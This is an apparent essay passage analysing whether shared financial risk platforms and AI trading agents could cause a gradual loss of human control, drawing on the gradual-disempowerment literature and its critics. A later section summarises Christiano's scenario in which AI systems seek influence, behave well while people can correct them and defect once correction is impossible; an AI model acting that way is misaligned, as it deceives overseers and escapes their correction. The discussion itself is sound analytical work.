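A second model that is only slightly worse can make the market as a whole more accurate, even though half the investors now have a poorer estimate. But the benefit depends heavily on how independent the models are. If the correlation between them is 0.5, a second model with an error of 20% makes the market slightly less accurate too. Risk models learn from much of the same price history, so their correlation is likely to be well above zero. A regulator would have to measure it before imposing a cap, and would need data from past crises to measure it properly.

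The cap would also favour existing customers. Large investors already on the best platform might keep it, while a small pension fund looking for its first risk system would find the quota full. Suppliers of weaker models would have less reason to improve if the law guaranteed them customers.

It may be better to let every firm use the best model but vary the rules attached to it, as Kohli did with the risk overlays, because no firm then has to use a worse forecast. Regulators could ask firms to set different time windows or to cut their positions in stages. But someone still has to sell first, and the first sellers usually get the best price. The managers of a fund whose rules made it wait would want a reason for its savers to bear the larger loss.

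## Does this amount to a loss of human control?

Some AI researchers argue that people could lose control of an economy without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It covers all of society, not just finance, but the process it describes is close to what critics of shared risk software fear.

### How people could lose influence gradually

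Economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies and governments need them. A company needs workers and customers, and most customers can pay only because they work too. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less.

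The next step in the argument is that AI takes over these roles. Earlier machines did only narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, but AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. Strikes would then lose their force, and people without wages would have less to spend. Where a market already rewards something harmful, AI would also pursue that reward more effectively than people do.

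Competition makes it hard to opt out. A company that insists on close human oversight would be slower than competitors that let AI decide. Companies would also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which would make automation harder to reverse.

The strength of this pressure depends heavily on whether clients move their money. Suppose two asset managers each run $100 billion. One lets AI make its decisions and earns 6% a year, while the other has people check everything and earns 5.8%. If no clients move, the second firm still has 49% of the combined assets after 20 years. If clients move 5% of its assets to the competitor every year, it ends up with less than 18%.

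A loss of influence in one part of society spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, and a government that supports millions of unemployed people gains power over them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in a growing economy. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, which Kulveit and colleagues think could lead to human extinction.

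Kulveit and colleagues mention finance only in passing. They list trading among the decisions that people have already handed to algorithms, and warn that markets might become too fast for people to take part in. Their possible remedies include limits on AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets. They don't use Aladdin or any other risk platform as an example in their main argument, and only parts of it apply to these platforms.

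| Step in the argument | Evidence from finance |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Asset managers still depend on savers' money |
| Machines replace people | Software estimates risk almost everywhere, but AI agents rarely trade |
| Competition punishes those who hold back | Managers who leave part of a risk limit unused may lose clients; nobody has measured the cost of overseeing AI |
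| The system drifts away from what people want | Bad capital rules had this effect on German banks and American insurers; there is no such evidence for risk platforms |

The biggest mismatch is that a risk platform replaces some of an investor's judgement without making the investor unnecessary. BlackRock earns fees only as long as pension funds, insurers and other clients have money to invest, and much of that money comes from wages. If AI caused wages to collapse, pension contributions would collapse too, but shared risk software would not be a major cause.

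### Measurable goals and accumulating damage

An earlier essay, *What failure looks like*, fits risk software more closely. In it, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. People can correct the measure for a while, but Christiano fears the corrections will eventually become too complicated for them. On paper, investors might still own profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into believing their money has had the effects they wanted.

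Financial firms have often optimised for reported risk rather than actual risk. The bond desk that trusted a wrong volatility estimate kept its reported VaR exactly at the limit while its true VaR nearly doubled. German banks reported lower risk on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. In both cases, people did the optimising, using fairly simple models.

Christiano's critics doubt that the pressure to pursue measurable goals is as strong as he suggests. A comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* points out that politicians ignore most of economists' advice on raising GDP, although GDP is easy to measure. This is a fair point about politicians, but a bank or insurer has much less freedom to ignore a number that sets its capital requirement.

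In the second half of Christiano's argument, people can no longer repair the measure. This has not happened in finance. The Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its market-risk rules, and American insurance regulators voted for modelling assumptions that raised capital requirements. These repairs were slow and imperfect, but the people who made them understood what was wrong.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system escapes control. An accumulative one follows smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have weakened society when a cyberattack cuts the electricity on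 three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, then collapse.

Kasirzadeh mentions automated trading and "risk assessment mechanisms" as ways AI's effects could spread through capital markets, but her scenario includes no shared risk platform. Christiano doesn't mention one either.

The market episodes since 1987 partly resemble her accumulative pattern. Portfolio insurance and the British pension funds' borrowing both grew for years before a shock started the selling. But markets recovered each time, and the damage did not accumulate from one episode to the next. A crash is also weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, which could continue in an economy that looks healthy, so monitoring only for crashes could miss it.

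### Three tests for risk platforms

Whether a quiet loss of control has occurred depends on what people can see, what they can change and who answers for the result.

Each client sees its own positions and limits but not those of other clients. Regulators see more, through stress exercises and registers of technology contracts, but they can't see how many of a platform's clients are close to a limit that depends on the same risk model. Even if the platform's supplier could work this out, it would have no authority to change the limits.

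Risk platforms therefore fail this test, though regulators probably saw even less before large platforms existed. Before the 1987 crash, nobody in authority knew how much the portfolio insurers' formulas would require them to sell, and a task force added it up only afterwards. Shared software could make such totals easier to compile, because clients already keep their positions in a common format.

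*Refusing or changing the output.* Clients can set their own limits, buy a second opinion or choose another supplier, as LACERA's search showed. The platforms pass this test for large investors that use them only to measure risk, but do worse for firms that also trade and keep their accounts on one. Several of these firms told the FCA that they stayed mainly because leaving was so hard. An insurer can't refuse an official loss estimate, though its regulators can change the formula.

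Being free to leave also gives a client hardly any control over what happens to the market, even though the decision is entirely hers. Suppose one of the ten investors with the same VaR limit switches to a model that doesn't make her sell. The other nine still sell $643 million, and the price falls 3.2% in the first round instead of 3.6%. She keeps her $215 million position and loses almost $7 million on it.

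Under BlackRock's public terms, Aladdin's users are responsible for their investment decisions. Each user answers to its own clients for its own portfolio, and most regulators answer for particular firms or markets. The Bank of England has a duty to protect financial stability and has stopped a sell-off, but it can only recommend changes to the Pensions Regulator's remit. As in 1987, no one has both the duty to explain a collective sale and the power to change the arrangement behind it.

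There is no good evidence that risk platforms have caused a quiet loss of control. People can't see the whole outcome and nobody is fully accountable for it, but neither problem began with the platforms, and most clients can still decide what to do with the figures. Better data could change this judgement, particularly if it showed that many clients have similar limits and sell when they reach them.

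### The same tests for AI agents

AI agents built on these platforms would make all three tests harder to pass. To see the combined effect, a regulator would have to know which AI models the agents use, what instructions firms have given them and which risk limits they follow. Firms often don't know this themselves, since most British firms say they don't know their suppliers' AI systems in depth. But a regulator can run copies of the agents in a simulated market and record what they do, which it can't do with human traders.

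A person who must approve an agent's decisions can in principle refuse them, but she may have only two minutes to check each one. Her ability to judge them may also fade, and in Meng and Chen's model this makes it harder to stop relying on agents than never to have started. People can use a kill switch as a last resort, but it can leave trades half finished.

People may lose influence even while they still take part in decisions. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well. In an investment firm, a manager might approve every trade but start each decision from an analysis that an agent wrote. She would still be in charge, but it would be hard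 to tell how much of each decision was hers.

A firm that uses an agent normally remains responsible for the agent's trades. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, discusses a company it calls an A-corp, which has a human owner and its own assets. This could give someone harmed by an agent a company to sue. An A-corp wouldn't help much after a sell-off in which fifty agents had each stayed within their limits, because a court might find that none of their companies had done anything wrong.

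The concerns about agents are mostly forecasts, because few firms let agents trade. There is a stronger case for worrying about agents than about risk platforms, but it rests on simulations, experiments and reasoning about incentives, while the platforms can be judged on decades of market history.

### Do the owners still decide?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they will still own the machines. Income from AI would go to its human owners, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people would own nearly everything rather than that everyone would lose power.

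David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this objection in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But he admitted that he had no decisive argument that human owners would lose their share, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

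For today's risk platforms, the critique is more convincing. The nurse's pension fund, not Aladdin, owns its bonds and the gains on them. But ownership gives her very little control. She wants a reliable income in retirement, her trustees turn that into a mandate, and the manager turns the mandate into limits on tracking error and VaR. Each step can lose something she cares about. Trustees and managers caused this problem long before AI, and an AI agent that follows the manager's limits perfectly won't necessarily serve her any better.

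The critique also argues that power concentrated in a few people is a more convincing danger than power lost by everyone. For Aladdin, this would mean worrying about BlackRock's managers, who choose the standard models' assumptions, rather than about the software. If that is the problem, there are familiar remedies, such as competition law, supervision or the proposal to separate Aladdin from BlackRock.

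There is little sign so far that BlackRock has abused such a position, and Becker and Opp found none in its work for the insurance regulators. Power over a model also doesn't give BlackRock control over what happens when its users act on it. BlackRock could change a correlation for many clients at once, but it couldn't make them all sell bonds or stop them once they had started. BlackRock could therefore have too much power while nobody controls the combined result of its clients' decisions.

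### Can better software increase control?

Refusing to delegate can also reduce people's control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and that an AI that really shared their goals could give them more effective control. Risk software already gives people more control on a small scale. Trustees may rely on software they can't inspect, but if it shows them that their shares and bonds would both lose money if interest rates rose, they have more control than trustees who find out afterwards.

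This benefit should be counted, but a model that is better for each user can make the market as a whole less accurate, as the example of the fifty banks showed. Whether better software increases control therefore depends on how similar the users' errors are and what rules they attach to the figures. No one has measured either for Aladdin's clients.

Nobody ever controlled market prices, and a government that tried to set them all would probably do great harm. But people can control a market's rules. They can limit borrowing, require cash reserves, halt trading or lend in an emergency. A quiet loss of control would mean that these powers no longer worked, or that people no longer knew when to use them.

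### Rescues and other corrections

The record is fairly reassuring on this measure. The Bank of England stopped the gilt sales of 2022 after buying less than a third of the maximum it had announced, and the Federal Reserve helped calm markets in 1987 and 1998.

Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, consider only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance, conflict and correction. People notice what new technology is doing to their societies and organise against it. In finance, some funds avoided the shares that BlackRock and BGI both owned, though no regulator required it.

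The criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but claims that society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that a correction in one part of society can shift the burden to another. If the state protects people from an economy that no longer needs them, they depend more on the state. Central bank rescues could have a similar effect because investors who expect another rescue have less reason to keep cash, so the central bank then has to be right every time.

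Speed matters more, because a problem that grows slowly can still cause a very fast crisis. In 2022 the Bank of England had only days to act. This is a difficulty for the argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond as it develops.

Rules change slowly too. Britain took five years, from 2021 to 2026, to begin overseeing critical suppliers directly. That is reasonable for cloud computing, which works much as it did in 2021. AI agents can change radically in that time, so regulators would have to either work much faster or write rules for agents that don't yet exist.

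### Where the comparison with advanced AI fails

A risk model, such as the one that estimates the example fund's VaR, has no aims, so it doesn't seek more clients or a larger role. In Christiano's worst scenario, by contrast, AI systems seek influence because training happened to reward it. They behave well while people can still correct them, and stop behaving well when a crisis makes correction impossible. When a risk figure has been conveniently low, as at the German banks, it has served people's interests.

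A risk model also cannot resist correction. If the modellers change a correlation, it calculates a new value-at-risk figure and does not hide or reverse the change. People may resist because the new figure would force them to sell assets or would reduce their bonuses, but a board can overrule or dismiss them. Christiano imagines leaders whose automated institutions ignore their orders. Nothing like that has happened with a risk platform.

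A risk model's formula also changes slowly. The model's estimates can double in a bad week, but the formula stays the same until someone revises it, so validators have time to compare the estimates with actual losses. An AI agent can behave differently after a new instruction, an update or a few days of learning from its own trades, so a firm may learn little from last month's tests about what the agent will do today.

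For these reasons, decades of experience with risk models can't show that advanced AI will be easy to control or that it will escape control.

### What carries over

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the argument convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue what people want, or if a few people end up with the power. Duvenaud told Wiblin that competition could push people out even if AI followed its operators' goals. The history of risk software bears on this disagreement. In October 1987 the portfolio insurers used formulas that did what the pension funds had asked for, and nobody was trying to gain power, but the insurers' combined selling made a crash worse. Software that does what its users ask can therefore contribute to an outcome none of them wanted. The crash didn't permanently disempower anyone, though, and at least one fund stopped selling.

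The problem of dependence also applies to AI, though firms can depend on software that isn't intelligent. They already find it hard to leave a supplier or to keep people who can challenge its model. They could come to depend on AI agents faster, because an agent can replace both the people who would have noticed its mistakes and the tools they used.

The effects that no single user can see would also remain, and it would still be hard to find anyone to answer for them. Each of the ten investors with the same VaR limit sells about $71 million in the first round. One sale that size would lower the price by less than 0.4%, and each investor can show her client the limit that required it. A regulator who examined them one at a time would find ten proper sales and nobody who could explain why the price had fallen by 3.6%. Replacing the ten investors with ten well-behaved AI agents would make the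 records more complete, but the regulator would still find nobody who could explain the fall.
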